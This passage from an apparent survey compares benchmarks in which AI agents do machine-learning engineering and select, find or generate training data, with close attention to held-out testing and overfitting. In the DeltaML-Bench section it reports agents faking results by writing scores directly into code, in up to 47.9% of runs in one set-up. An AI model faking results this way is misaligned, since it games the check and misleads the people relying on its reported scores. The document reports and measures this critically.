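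Neither tool can detect an agent that remembers the idea behind a winning solution and writes fresh code for it. The familiarity and rewriting tests covered only GPT-4o, which won medals in fewer than a tenth of the competitions. Chan and colleagues say the results may not hold for later models. Agents in their experiments did well mainly on competitions that ended by 2022. Memorisation could explain this, but so could the fact that more recent competitions are often harder.

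### Other benchmarks, from looser to tighter data

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri et al., 2026) is among the least restrictive of these benchmarks. It takes 20 tasks from machine-learning papers, each with a problem, a dataset and a measure of success. The agent gets no starting code but may use the internet and pretrained models. The benchmark then compares the agent's result with the best published one. The 14 agents first tested, which used models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, beat the best published result in four tasks. AIRA2 later did so in six.

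Lupidi and colleagues remove every dataset column that the task doesn't need, partly to keep out hints to the solution, so the agent never has to decide which columns it can trust.

MLAgentBench, an earlier set of 13 tasks from Kaggle and elsewhere, supplies a simple working solution along with the data and measures how often an agent improves on that solution by at least 10%. RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, has seven research-engineering tasks of up to eight hours, and its results include 71 attempts by human experts. Some of its tasks, such as writing faster GPU code, have little to do with training data.

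Two newer benchmarks base their tasks on published papers. In *ResearchGym* (2026), the task description specifies the research goal, the training data and the results of earlier methods, but leaves out the paper's own method.

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) gives the agent a paper, its code and its dataset, and tests whether the agent can improve on the published result. The 48 tasks use real research code, which is often untidy. With a basic scaffold, GPT-5 succeeded in 9.4% of six-hour runs. A scaffold that searches over many solutions raised this to 33.9%, and to 49.0% in twelve-hour runs.

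The search scaffold helped Claude Sonnet 4 less, raising its result from 24.5% to 30.2% in the shorter runs but lowering it from 22.9% to 19.8% in the longer ones. Moukpe and colleagues also checked for faked results, such as scores written directly into the code. Even with the data supplied, the rate of faked results reached 47.9% in one of the set-ups with the basic scaffold, while they detected none with the search scaffold.

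*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent fixed data and lets it edit only the training code. A script that the agent may not edit loads the data and computes the score. The agent has no internet access and, in six of the seven tasks, no pretrained models. Each task lasts between 40 minutes and two hours on one GPU. The design follows autoresearch, a 2026 project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which agents repeatedly edit the training code of a small language model and measure the result.

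Seven agents each attempted every task five times. Claude Opus 4.7 improved on the starting code the most, by 30.2% on average, and Qwen 3.6+ the least, by 18.8%. The top four agents were within about two points of each other. Opus launched the fewest training scripts and Qwen the most, often 20 to 30 per run on the heaviest tasks. Many of Qwen's attempts only adjusted the settings of one design, whereas Opus tried several designs and then focused on the best.

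*1GC-7RC* also has the clearest evidence on ensembling. GPT-5.5 was the only agent that regularly combined different kinds of model, and these blends gave it the best single run in four of the seven tasks. However, three of those four tasks are graded on validation data, and GPT-5.5 ran the scoring script on its candidates as it worked. Some of its advantage may therefore come from tuning its blends to the examples used for grading.

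Locking the data fixes the set of examples, but the agent still decides how to use them. In the forecasting task, the winning run by Kimi K2.6 trained on the training and validation data together. In the image tasks, the training code can crop or flip each picture as it loads.

### What a supplied dataset tests

An agent can need a lot of skill with data even when the benchmark supplies the dataset. Kampa and colleagues describe many MLE-bench tasks as more about data than about model design. In the contest on magnetic interactions, for example, the agent gets the three-dimensional position of every atom in a molecule and has to turn those positions into features (quantities that help a model predict), such as the distance between two atoms.

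The agent also has to split its data sensibly. In the lung-disease competition, an agent that divided the records at random could end up with the same patient in both its training and validation data. Its in-loop score would then be too high, and it might choose the wrong model. Experts make this mistake too. In one speech-recognition competition, Chan and colleagues' data-preparation script failed to keep the test speakers separate from the training speakers.

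Leakage is a harder case. It occurs when the data contain information that would not be available in real use. A careful engineer would notice that the username field in the pizza data gives away the answer and would remove it. MLE-bench can test whether an agent finds such a leak, but it gives a higher score to an agent that keeps the field.

A benchmark that supplies the dataset cannot test whether an agent knows what data to collect. If a cactus classifier keeps failing on photographs taken at dusk, a person might collect more of them, but the agent can only make better use of the few it was given.

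Many teams start from data they already hold, as these benchmarks assume, although researchers are rarely given a clean dataset and a scoring rule. H&M had two years of its own purchase records and wanted better recommendations, and it could not have found a substitute for those records on the web. The organisations behind the 75 competitions offered a total of almost $2 million in prizes, which suggests that building a good model from existing data is worth paying for.

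The reply is limited because, before each contest opened, someone had to choose which records to release, label them, write the documentation and pick the measure of success. A company that uses an agent on its own data would still have to do that work, and studies of people doing the job would be needed to show how much of it this work makes up. The reply is also weaker for post-training language models, where a developer may have a base model and a goal but no obvious dataset to start from.

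## Controlled experiments in which only the data may vary

An agent can win a medal on MLE-bench through better features, a better model or a longer search, and the medal doesn't show which mattered. To isolate the effect of the data, some researchers fix the starting model, the training recipe and the evaluation, and let entrants change only the training set. Any difference between two scores must then come from the data or from chance.

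### DataComp

The design comes from *DataComp*, a 2023 benchmark for human entrants. Earlier contests had also compared datasets, but those were far smaller than the sets of billions of captioned images then used to train the leading image models.

DataComp provides a pool of 12.8 billion captioned pictures from the public web, and entrants in its filtering track choose which to keep. Standard code then trains a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with captions, and evaluates it on 38 tests. A full-size training run takes about 40,000 GPU-hours, so DataComp also offers three smaller versions, the smallest of which takes four GPU-hours.

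DataComp lets entrants decide how many image-text pairs to keep, but it fixes the number of examples the model processes so that a larger set doesn't also mean more training. At the largest scale, the model goes through a set of 6.4 billion pairs twice and a set of 3.2 billion four times. Under this rule, small, strictly filtered sets can beat larger ones. A set of 1.4 billion pairs produced a model with 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test. OpenAI's original CLIP model, with the same design and the same amount of computing, reached 75.5%.

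A second track, Bring Your Own Data, keeps the training recipe fixed but allows data from any source that doesn't overlap with the tests. In early trials, adding 109 million examples from outside the pool to filtered sets raised ImageNet accuracy by up to 1.2 points. The recipe can therefore stay fixed even when outside data is allowed, and later experiments with agents differ on whether they allow it.

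DataComp also kept three test sets secret for a year so that entrants could not tune their data to them. Some of the agent experiments have no such safeguard.

### Curation-Bench

In DataComp, entrants submit a finished dataset. Kang and colleagues wanted to see how an agent arrives at one, so Curation-Bench lets it submit a dataset, see the score and try again. They define a task by six items:

τ = (M₀, D_pool, B, T, E, C)

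The starting model M₀, the recipe T and the evaluation E have the same roles as in the earlier formula, S = E(T(M, D)). D_pool is the candidate pool, and C is the set of constraints, such as the file format and the contamination rules. The agent writes a policy π, a program that turns the pool into a training set of at most B examples. This set replaces D in the formula.

In the main task, M₀ is LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes pictures and text, before it is trained to follow instructions about pictures. The pool has 665,298 examples from six sources. More than half come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, while other sources cover skills such as reading text in a picture. The limit, B, is 10,000.

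The agent has ten rounds. In each round, it writes or revises its program and submits a dataset. The benchmark then trains a fresh copy of M₀ on that dataset for one pass and returns the model's scores on eight tests of image understanding.

The automatic check for test overlap blocks a dataset if, for any test, the rate of exact copies reaches 10% or the rate of near copies (those sharing many eight-word sequences) reaches 20%. Lower rates trigger a warning at most, so smaller amounts of copying can get through.

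### How much the choice of data was worth

The best agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.7. ARDS, ICONS and LESS in the table are selection methods designed by people.

| Training data | Average score | Share of the full-data gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 0% |
| 10,000 random examples, average of ten runs | 31.9 | 37% |
| 10,000 random examples, best of the ten runs | 32.5 | 45% |
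| 10,000 chosen by ARDS | 33.2 | 53% |
| 10,000 chosen by ICONS | 33.3 | 54% |
| 10,000 chosen by LESS | 33.6 | 58% |
| 10,000 chosen by Claude Code | 33.7 | 59% |
| The whole pool | 37.1 | 100% |

Training on the whole pool raises the score from 28.8 to 37.1, a gain of 8.3 points. Training on Claude Code's selection, which contains 1.5% of the examples, raises it to 33.7, a gain of 4.9 points, or 59% of the gain from the whole pool.

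Most of the 59% has little to do with the agent's judgement, because random selection already gets 37%. Repeated attempts also help, since a session's result is its best score in ten rounds, and the best of ten random tries will beat the average. The random runs had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If their scores are normally distributed, the highest of ten would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly 32.4, close to the 32.5 that Kang and colleagues observed.

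Measured against 32.5, Claude Code's lead is 1.2 points, or 14% of the full-data gain. That is still substantial, since a random set of 100,000 examples also averaged 33.7. The agent's choices therefore raised the score about as much as using ten times the data.

The comparison with human-designed methods is closer. LESS averaged only 0.1 points lower than the agent. It estimates how much each example would help on the target tests, and uses about as much computing as ten rounds of the agent. The other agents scored 33.3 (Codex with GPT-5.4), 33.2 (Qwen3.5) and 32.8 (Kimi K2.5), level with the published methods or below them.

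However, a general agent is easier to move to a new problem. Kang and colleagues also ran Claude Code on the smallest version of DataComp, where it averaged 0.166 over the 38 tests. The best existing filter scored 0.147, and the unfiltered pool scored 0.134. By then only 8.77 million of that version's 12.8 million pictures were available because the other links had stopped working, so scores from different years may not be comparable.

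### What the agents tried

Kang and colleagues also examined how the agents searched. They had Claude Opus 4.7 mark each round with any of four labels that applied:

- *New policy family*: the agent moved to a different kind of strategy, for example from filtering by length to scoring examples by how the model learns from them.
- *Grounded*: the agent based the change on concrete evidence, such as test errors or earlier runs.
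- *Effective*: the change improved the score.
- *Shallow*: the agent made a small, reactive change for a weak reason.

In one session, Claude Code started with a balanced mix of sources and scored 33.06. In the second round it favoured long answers, which did worse. In the remaining eight rounds it changed only how many examples came from each source, and it finished at 33.74. The last two changes marked as effective raised the score by 0.07 and 0.04 points. Both gains are much smaller than the spread between random runs, so they could easily be luck.

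That session was typical. The agents rarely crashed (fewer than ten times in over 500 rounds), but they mostly adjusted source ratios, length thresholds and random seeds. This is a reasonable way to use ten rounds, because a small change to a working policy will probably still work, whereas a new kind of policy takes more programming and may fail. But it means the first workable idea largely determines the result.

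Kang and colleagues tested whether better instructions could change this. They tried four sets, which they call scaffolds, although the software around the model stayed the same. Two were optional: a list of possible strategies and a collection of short guides to published methods. The other two were binding. "Self-research" required the agent to write down an observation, a hypothesis and an expected effect before each change. "Adapt papers" required it to base each round on a specific published method, adapted to the pool.

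| Instructions | Average score | Best score | New policy family | Grounded | Effective | Shallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% | 57% | 30% | 47% |
| List of strategies | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% | 51% | 23% | 46% |
| Guides to papers | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% | 70% | 27% | 37% |
| Self-research | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% | 91% | 23% | 9% |
| Adapt papers | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% | 100% | 20% | 0% |

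The optional instructions changed the agent's plans more than its programs. The agent would mention a sophisticated method and then adjust the source ratios again. Under the "adapt papers" instruction, it tried new kinds of policy in two-thirds of rounds, and one of them gave the best result of all, 34.9, compared with 34.5 for ICONS with 100,000 examples. That policy picked examples on which the model made large errors, then dropped those with the largest errors because they were probably garbled.

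The average under "adapt papers" was only 0.3 points higher than with no extra instructions, and results ranged from 32.6 to 34.9. "Self-research" gave the agent good reasons for nearly every change but lowered its score, so the labels are a poor guide to data quality. "Adapt papers" combined several rules, including a ban on overused strategies and a requirement to rotate between types of method, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The instructions also made part of the research decision for the agent, so the 34.9 partly reflects how people designed them.

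When Kang and colleagues extended the sessions to 50 rounds, average results kept improving. Some improvement was inevitable, since extra rounds can raise a session's best score but never lower it. Every Curation-Bench score is an in-loop score, because the agent sees its results on the eight tests after every round and those same results determine its final score.

### In-loop gains and held-out tests

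To find out whether such gains hold up elsewhere, Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, used separate tests for the search and the final grade. Their agents saw only the scores from the search tests, which also decided the winning strategy. The researchers then ran the winning model on held-out tests without ever showing the agents the results.

There are four tasks. In two, the agents choose 384 worked solutions from a pool of 3,840 to fine-tune a model for mathematics or programming. In the third, they decide the order in which a smaller model practises a fixed set of mathematics problems. In the fourth, they design the reward this smaller model receives for its answers. A reward is part of the training recipe rather than the data, so the fourth task tests a different skill.

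The table compares the agents' strategies with simple baselines: random selection, random order, and a reward for correct final answers only. Each score is the percentage of problems the model solves in at least one of several attempts. The agents' scores come from the larger of two set-ups, which runs three lines of research in parallel.

| Task | In-loop, baseline | In-loop, agents | Held-out average, baseline | Held-out average, agents |
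|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing mathematics data | 43.3% | 56.7% | 59.7% | 63.7% |
| Choosing programming data | 39.9% | 48.1% | 32.4% | 35.1% |
| Ordering the problems | 49.0% | 54.4% | 12.5% | 14.4% |
| Designing the reward | 49.0% | 52.4% | 12.5% | 15.5% |

The agents improved on the baseline in every row, including on tests they had never seen. Gains on unseen tests are better evidence of useful data choices than an in-loop score alone. These gains are smaller than the in-loop ones, but the tests differ in difficulty, so the sizes are hard to compare.

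The figures are also for the best of three runs, chosen by in-loop score. The largest gain on any single test was 13.3 points on the 2025 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, which means the model solved four more problems than the baseline. The three runs in that set-up solved an average of two more than the baseline.

Later in the search for mathematics data, the agents' average in-loop score rose from 47.8% to 54.4%, which on its own would have suggested continued progress. Over the same period, their average on the held-out 2025 AIME fell from a peak of 46.7% to 41.1%, still above the baseline's 33.3%. Ding and colleagues consider this consistent with overfitting, with the agents finding data that suited the in-loop problems in particular. Across the three runs, the number of AIME problems solved fell from 42 to 37 out of a possible 90, so chance may account for some of the decline.

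Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw no such decline on MLE-bench, where test results kept improving as long as the search used a fixed, hidden validation set. But their validation examples came from the same source as the test. Here the in-loop test was a single year's competition with only 30 problems, and the held-out tests were different competitions and problem sets. An agent that collects its own data will often have a small or imperfect test to guide it, like the one here.

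Besides adjusting ratios, Ding and colleagues' agents used earlier results to decide which examples to include. In one programming run, experiments suggested that repetitive solutions were harmful but that simply choosing shorter ones didn't help. The agents combined these findings in a policy that replaced repetitive solutions with less repetitive ones of similar length. This policy had the highest in-loop score of the run.

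The system has separate agents for planning, programming and analysis, and a shared record of findings. It beat each of four simpler versions, including one without the record, on both in-loop and held-out scores. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than any in the Curation-Bench experiments, so the richer strategies may be due as much to the model as to how the work was organised.

### Fixed recipes with outside data

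Three other experiments keep the recipe fixed, or nearly fixed, but allow new data. RSIBench-Data, from Meng and colleagues, gives the agent 16 hours and $500 of training to improve a 35-billion-parameter base model. The agent may use permitted public sources and may have Claude Opus 4.8 generate worked examples. The four agents were Claude Code with Opus 4.8, Claude Code with Sonnet 5, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Terra. They attempted six tests.

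| Test | Starting model | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 12.0% | 33.0% | 46.0% (Opus 4.8) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (the same, in more languages) | 7.0% | 5.0% | 22.0% (Sonnet 5) |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs) | 0.0% | 1.0% | 9.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 61.0% | 52.0% | 65.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 30.0% | 33.3% | 53.3% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
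| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 1.1% | 5.6% | 20.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

In 4 of the 24 combinations of agent and test, training on the agent's data made the model worse. The ranking of the agents also changed from test to test, and a different agent led each of the three software-repair tests. Each combination was run only once, so some of those changes in ranking are probably due to chance.

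Meng and colleagues emphasise that agents use feedback unreliably. In 18 of the 23 runs that continued after their best attempt, the last attempt scored lower than the best, and in the other five the two were equal. These counts are weak evidence for the claim, because no attempt can score higher than the best one.

The first attempt remained the best in 10 of the 24 runs. Half the runs had two to four valid attempts, and the other half had at least five. If the order of attempts made no difference, we would expect the first to be best in about eight runs at most, ties aside. On this measure, there is no sign that revising the data after feedback worked better than just trying again. Individual runs could still improve sharply. On AIME 2026, Sonnet 5 scored no more than 15% in each of its first eight attempts, then 55% in the ninth.

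RSIBench-Data has no held-out problems, because the official score comes from a fresh run on the same problems that guided the search. Even so, the official score often differed from the search score. The average gap was 3.9 points across the three tests that don't involve software repair, and the model Sonnet 5 chose for GPQA Diamond fell from 64% in the search to 52% in the official run. A search that relies on such noisy scores will sometimes pick the wrong dataset.

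DataMaster, from Du and colleagues, goes further by letting the agent search the open web. The agent alternates between two steps. In one, it looks for new datasets and adds them to a shared collection. In the other, it cleans and combines the data it has, trains the model and records the score.

On the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite, DataMaster raised the medal rate from 35.9% to 68.2% without changing the learning algorithm. Part of this gain was easy to get, because Du and colleagues had removed the data-handling code from the starting programs. When DataMaster started from complete programs, the rate rose from 45.5% to 72.7%.

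Outside data explains little of the improvement. In a separate test on ten competitions, the full system won nine medals and a version without web search won eight. The system won seven without the steps that clean and combine data, and five without its memory of earlier attempts. On Kaggle tasks, which come with suitable data, most of the benefit seems to come from using the provided data well. Web search should matter more in PostTrainBench, where DataMaster raised a small model's average from 8.5% to 31.2%, but Du and colleagues did not test the system without web search there.

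Luo, Ru and colleagues (2026) present DataAgent in *Exploring Autonomous Agentic Data Engineering for Model Specialization*. The agent plans and generates training data for a fixed student model with the help of a fixed teacher model. They compared seven language models as the agent, on science, programming and finance. GPT-5.2 did best, with an average relative gain of 57.29%, which would raise a student's score from 20% to about 31%. According to Ding and colleagues, the agent sees public scores and examples of the student's mistakes. The final grade comes from retraining the student on the chosen dataset and testing it on private data.

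| Experiment | Outside data | What else the agent may change | Separate held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp, filtering track | No | Nothing | Yes, three secret test sets |
| DataComp, Bring Your Own Data | Any source that doesn't overlap with the tests | Nothing | Yes, three secret test sets |
| Curation-Bench | No | Nothing | No |
| Agentic Data Engineering | No | The reward, in one task | Yes |
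| RSIBench-Data | Permitted public sources and generated examples | A few training settings | No, the same problems again |
| DataMaster | The open web | Features and data loading | None described after the final choice |
| DataAgent | Generated examples | Nothing | Yes |

Information from outside the pool can also reach the trained model. In another version of Curation-Bench, the agent has a second model rewrite the examples it selects. After ten rounds, the score was 34.1 with one rewriting model and 32.8 with another, so some of what the trained model learned came from the rewriting model rather than the pool.

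### What the pool and the recipe leave out

When the training recipe is fixed, a gain can be attributed to the data, but an agent given a closed pool starts after much of the data work is done. DataComp's organisers tried to download about 40 billion images and got 16.8 billion. They then removed unsafe material (about 19% of the total) and near copies of test images (about 3%). They also blurred faces and published the list of links under an open licence.

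The Curation-Bench pool is even more convenient, since LLaVA's developers assembled it to train the same model that the agent is improving. This helps explain why random examples do so well. Ten thousand random web pages would presumably teach the model much less about answering questions about pictures. A high score shows that an agent can choose well among examples that are nearly all relevant. Tests of dataset search are needed to show whether it could have found them.

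The fixed recipe may also suit some datasets better than others, which is a less visible problem. For example, Du and colleagues gave DataMaster's best PostTrainBench data to DataFlex, a system that adjusts the selection and weighting of examples during training. The average score was 19.1%, against 31.2% with DataMaster's own training. The dataset was the same in both cases, so the 12-point difference must come from the training or from chance. Du and colleagues instead take it as a sign that good data matters more than clever training.

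Data can also be hard to separate from the training recipe. In RSIBench-Data, the agent decides which parts of each worked example the model should learn to imitate. On SWE-bench Verified, training on only the final actions gave an in-loop score of 39%, while training on every step gave 8%. Some training settings also changed, so the difference can't be attributed to this choice alone. Many engineers would call the choice part of the recipe, and it may have mattered more than which examples the agent chose.

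A fixed training system can hold a model back. In a side experiment, Meng and colleagues had an agent running on Kimi K2.6 improve another copy of Kimi K2.6. The agent's data raised the score from 8% to 21% over several attempts, but the untrained copy scored 33%. To check whether training itself was lowering the score, the agent trained the model on a single short example with a negligible learning rate, and the model still scored only 22%. Much of the shortfall may therefore have come from the shared training and testing system, which the agent could not change.

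Some evidence suggests that good data remains good in other settings. DataComp's filters ranked in much the same order at all four scales. *AutoData* (2026) reports a similar result for agents. Its agent searched for rules for selecting pretraining text over a few hundred steps, testing them on a small GPT-2 model, and the resulting rules also worked for several larger models. Both findings concern model size, though, and neither shows that datasets would rank the same under a different training method.

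Researchers could test whether the ranking of agents depends on the training recipe, using little compute, by retraining the same starting model on each agent's final dataset with two or three different recipes. If the ranking stayed the same, they could say that one agent chose better data, but if it changed, they could say only that the agent chose better data for a particular recipe. That narrower result would still be useful to a company that needs data for its existing training system.

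## Tests of finding or generating a dataset

Some benchmarks give the agent only a written request, with no pool of data to choose from. The agent finds or generates a dataset, and the evaluator trains a fixed model on it. As in Curation-Bench, the agent controls only the data, but here the data can come from almost anywhere.

### Earlier work on dataset search

Researchers worked on dataset search long before ML agents existed. Many data portals still match a user's keywords against each dataset's title and description. The survey by Li and colleagues describes three newer approaches. Content-aware search also examines the data themselves. Relationship search looks for datasets that fit one the user already has, such as tables that share a column with it. Task-oriented search ranks datasets by how well they would serve a stated purpose.

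Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Task-Oriented Dataset Search in the Era of Large Language Models*, built a search system that learns from scientific papers which datasets researchers use for which tasks. Huang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Data Skills*, measured how often an agent's first choice was the right dataset. The agent was right for 80.77% of requests when it had a written guide to each dataset, 9.62 percentage points more than without the guides. The test has no training step, so it can't show whether a dataset counted as wrong would have worked just as well.

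Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSearch*, did train models on the datasets their system built. The user names only what the model should predict, such as a patient's medical insurance costs, and the system builds a training table from a collection of undocumented tables. A language model first guesses which facts would help, such as age and smoking. It then looks for columns that seem to contain them and for tables it can join through a shared identifier. With GPT-4, the system returned a usable dataset for 16 of 20 requests on a collection of 120 tables, and for 8 of 11 on a collection of 1,534.

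For the insurance request, only 6 of the 19 tables the system shortlisted were relevant, and it chose tables about house prices. For a request about admission to MBA programmes, it missed the original table but joined two others. The resulting classifier reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.97, slightly below the score with the original table. A test that only checked for the original table would count both cases as failures.

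### DatasetResearch

DatasetResearch, which Li and colleagues released in August 2025, covers text datasets and lets some agents generate the data. It has 208 requests, or "demands", each based on a real dataset called the reference set. Of the reference sets, 91 come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models and datasets, and 117 from Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to their code and data. To write each request, OpenAI's o3 model read the dataset's documentation or its paper's abstract, along with some samples, and described the contents and format without naming the dataset.

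The Hugging Face datasets all require approval for access, so the agent has to find or make a substitute. Li and colleagues compared three kinds of agent:

- *Search agents* (GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, both with web search) name several public datasets on Hugging Face. A program takes the first one that downloads and keeps at most 1,000 examples.
- *Generation agents* (o3) write 500 examples, ten at a time. In one version, o3 also sees a real example from the reference set.
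- *Deep research agents* (commercial tools from OpenAI, Google and xAI) search the whole web in many steps. People had to operate them by hand, so they attempted only 20 of the requests.

The benchmark fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, on each returned dataset with the same settings. It then tests the model on the reference set and divides the result by the score of a copy trained on the reference set itself:

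normalised score = S_eval / S_ref

If the agent's data lead to 30% accuracy and the reference set leads to 60%, the normalised score is 0.5. Li and colleagues also had o3 compare a description of each returned dataset with a description of the reference set and rate the match from 0 to 10. They sorted the requests by hand into 51 that depend mainly on facts and 157 that depend mainly on reasoning.

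| Training data | Knowledge tasks | Reasoning tasks | Match of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 11.8% | – |
| Search, GPT-4o mini | 12.1% | 17.4% | 5.5 |
| Search, GPT-4o | 41.9% | 27.5% | 5.7 |
| Generation, o3, request only | 37.9% | 67.3% | 8.6 |
| Generation, o3, with one real example | 39.0% | 72.7% | 8.7 |

Li and colleagues concluded that search is better for knowledge tasks and generation is better for reasoning tasks. They attribute this to existing datasets covering a wider range of facts, and to o3 writing well-structured answers that set out the reasoning. The scores are out of date because much stronger models have replaced these agents. The conclusion could still hold for newer agents, so it matters whether the experiment supports it.

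### Search against generation

On knowledge tasks, search leads generation by only 3 points across 51 requests. This could easily be chance, and there is no estimate of how much the scores would change if the agents ran again. Generation leads by 45 points across 157 requests on reasoning tasks, which is far too large to plausibly be chance.

However, the search used GPT-4o, while the generation used o3, a stronger reasoner. The choice of model can matter a great deal, since replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o raised the search score on knowledge tasks from 12% to 42%. Separating the effect of the method from that of the model would require using the same model for both jobs.

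The reformatting may also have put the search agents at a disadvantage. After each search, o3 converted the dataset into pairs of inputs and outputs. The published instructions given to o3 include the dataset's documentation and samples but not the original request. Suppose the request was for multiple-choice questions answered with a letter, and the dataset has the answers written out in full. The converted examples would probably keep the full answers, the trained model would learn to answer the same way, and the test might mark its answers wrong. A generation agent has the required format from the start. Many modern agents could fix such a mismatch with a few lines of code, so the low search scores are weak evidence that suitable data didn't exist.

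Li and colleagues suggest testing a dataset without training, by putting a few of its examples in the model's instructions. They regard the results as close to those from fine-tuning, but on knowledge tasks the two tests rank the data differently. Data from the GPT-4o search agent did best in fine-tuning, but with five of its examples in the instructions, the model scored 10.2%, slightly below its score with no examples. With five generated examples, it scored 23.9%.

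The paper's most prominent result comes from the 20 requests that the deep research agents attempted. The best of these agents scored about 0.22, while generation scored close to 0.5. But Li and colleagues picked the 20 requests on which the GPT-4o search agent did worst. Some of these requests may have no good public dataset, which hurts any search agent more than one that writes its own data. On others, GPT-4o may have been unlucky, in which case its score would probably rise on a second attempt. If they had picked the 20 requests on which o3 did worst, generation would have looked weaker. A random sample would have given a fairer comparison.

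There is also a problem with the divisor, S_ref. Li and colleagues both train and test the reference model on the reference set, and they describe no split that would keep the training and test items apart. If the items overlap, the reference model can memorise some of the answers and S_ref will be too high. (Training uses at most 1,000 examples, so the overlap would be only partial for larger sets.)

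In a hypothetical case, an agent's data lead to 54% accuracy and separate examples from the reference source would lead to 60%, so the agent's score should be 0.90. If memorisation raises the reference result to 90%, the score drops to 0.60. All agents' results on a given request are divided by the same reference result, so their ranking on that request doesn't change. But a score of 22% or 73% may not show how far the agent's data fall short of ideal data.

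Li and colleagues recommend that agents combine the two methods, and *AutoSFT* (2026) provides newer evidence that this helps. Its basic system selects examples from a prepared pool and may edit them. An additional component writes new examples for particular skills and keeps only those that pass an automatic check. With this component, the best score rose from 78.15 to 81.58 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas, and from 49.02 to 51.95 on IFBench, a similar test. The score for one skill, repeating the user's prompt, stayed near 40% for eight rounds. It rose to 75.6% in the ninth, when the system generated a batch of examples for that skill.

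*AutoDataBench*, by Luo, Wang and colleagues, tests a harder form of generation than writing question-and-answer pairs. Agents must write complete tasks for training other agents, each with a working software environment and a program that checks the result. The benchmark judges each task on its own, without a training run. One requirement is that the model the task is meant to improve should solve it in one to four of six attempts, because a task that is always or never solved teaches little. At least 75% of every agent's tasks fell outside this range. The tasks within it usually targeted the right weaknesses, but no agent scored above 0.20 out of 1 in the standard 45 minutes.

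### HuDS-Bench and NDCG

DatasetResearch uses only one dataset from each search. In October 2026, *From Intent to Improvement* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues) introduced HuDS-Bench, which scores the whole ranked list. Its 200 requests concern Hugging Face, whose records listed about 910,000 datasets in March 2026. In 130 requests, the user describes the data they need by features such as task, language and licence. The other 70 depend on links between resources, as in a request for the datasets used to train a certain model.

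Chen and colleagues collected the top 20 results from each of 15 search systems, which gave 24,908 request-dataset pairs. A language model graded each pair 2 for a strong match, 1 for a partial match or 0 for a mismatch. A researcher independently graded about a tenth of the pairs and gave the same grade as the model 84.1% of the time.

The main measure is NDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. It gives credit for each relevant dataset, and more credit the higher the dataset is in the list. The usual version divides each grade by a number that grows with the position i, adds up the results, and compares the total with that of the best possible list:

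DCG@k = the sum of grade_i / log₂(i + 1) over positions 1 to k

NDCG@k = DCG@k / (DCG@k of the best possible list)

Suppose someone searches for labelled aerial photographs of columnar cacti. The first result contains aerial photographs of deserts (grade 1), the second contains houseplants (grade 0) and the third is exactly right (grade 2). For these three results,

DCG@3 = 1/1 + 0/1.58 + 2/2 = 2.00

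The best order of the grades is 2, 1, 0, which gives a total of 2/1 + 1/1.58 + 0/2 = 2.63. NDCG@3 is therefore 2.00 / 2.63 = 0.76. If the search had missed another exact match, the best list would have grades 2, 2 and 1 and a total of 3.76, and NDCG@3 would fall to 0.53.

Chen and colleagues also present AgenticDS, a search agent. A planner turns the request into firm requirements and preferences. A fixed program then searches the dataset descriptions and follows links between datasets, models and papers. A critic reads the evidence on each candidate, including sample records where available, and can start another round of searching. In one example, the user wanted the datasets used to train the model PicoLM-0.5M. Text search returned benchmarks with a similar name, while AgenticDS followed the links to three training sets whose descriptions don't name the model.

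AgenticDS scored 0.615 on NDCG@10, compared with 0.517 for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and 0.514 for OpenAI's, Codex. All three systems ran on the same language model, GLM-5.2, so the test used only the scaffolds of Claude Code and Codex and doesn't show how well Anthropic's or OpenAI's own models search. Google Dataset Search, a public search engine that depends heavily on dataset descriptions, scored 0.022.

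AgenticDS may have had an advantage on the 70 link-based requests, because Chen and colleagues wrote them from the same map of links that AgenticDS searches. Without the links, it scored 0.531, only slightly above Claude Code. But its lead over the two coding agents was statistically clear only on the 130 descriptive requests, where the shared map should matter least.

### Training on the search results

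To test whether better search leads to better models, Chen and colleagues wrote one request each for mathematics, code and medicine. For each search method, they took up to 2,000 examples from each usable dataset among the top five results and used them to fine-tune three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used the same procedure for every method to choose the learning rate and number of passes on separate development data. The training scores in the table are averages over the three models, on eight tests in total.

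| Search method | NDCG@10 | Mathematics | Code | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 35.3 | 42.1 | 53.1 | 43.5 |
| Hybrid search (keywords and meaning) | 0.489 | 46.0 | 49.2 | 54.1 | 49.8 |
| Keyword search with reranking | 0.492 | 41.1 | 44.9 | 58.1 | 48.0 |
| Codex | 0.514 | 41.1 | 46.2 | 57.7 | 48.3 |
| Claude Code | 0.517 | 42.4 | 47.0 | 58.5 | 49.3 |
| AgenticDS | 0.615 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 59.0 | 52.8 |

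AgenticDS came first in all three subjects, although its lead was under half a point in code and medicine. In mathematics, its data helped the weakest model most, raising Llama-3.1-8B's score by 25.1 points but that of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the strongest of the three, by only 3.7. Training on relevant data could also lower scores. On MedQA, a test based on medical exams, training on the hybrid search's results reduced the average from 51.4 to 49.4.

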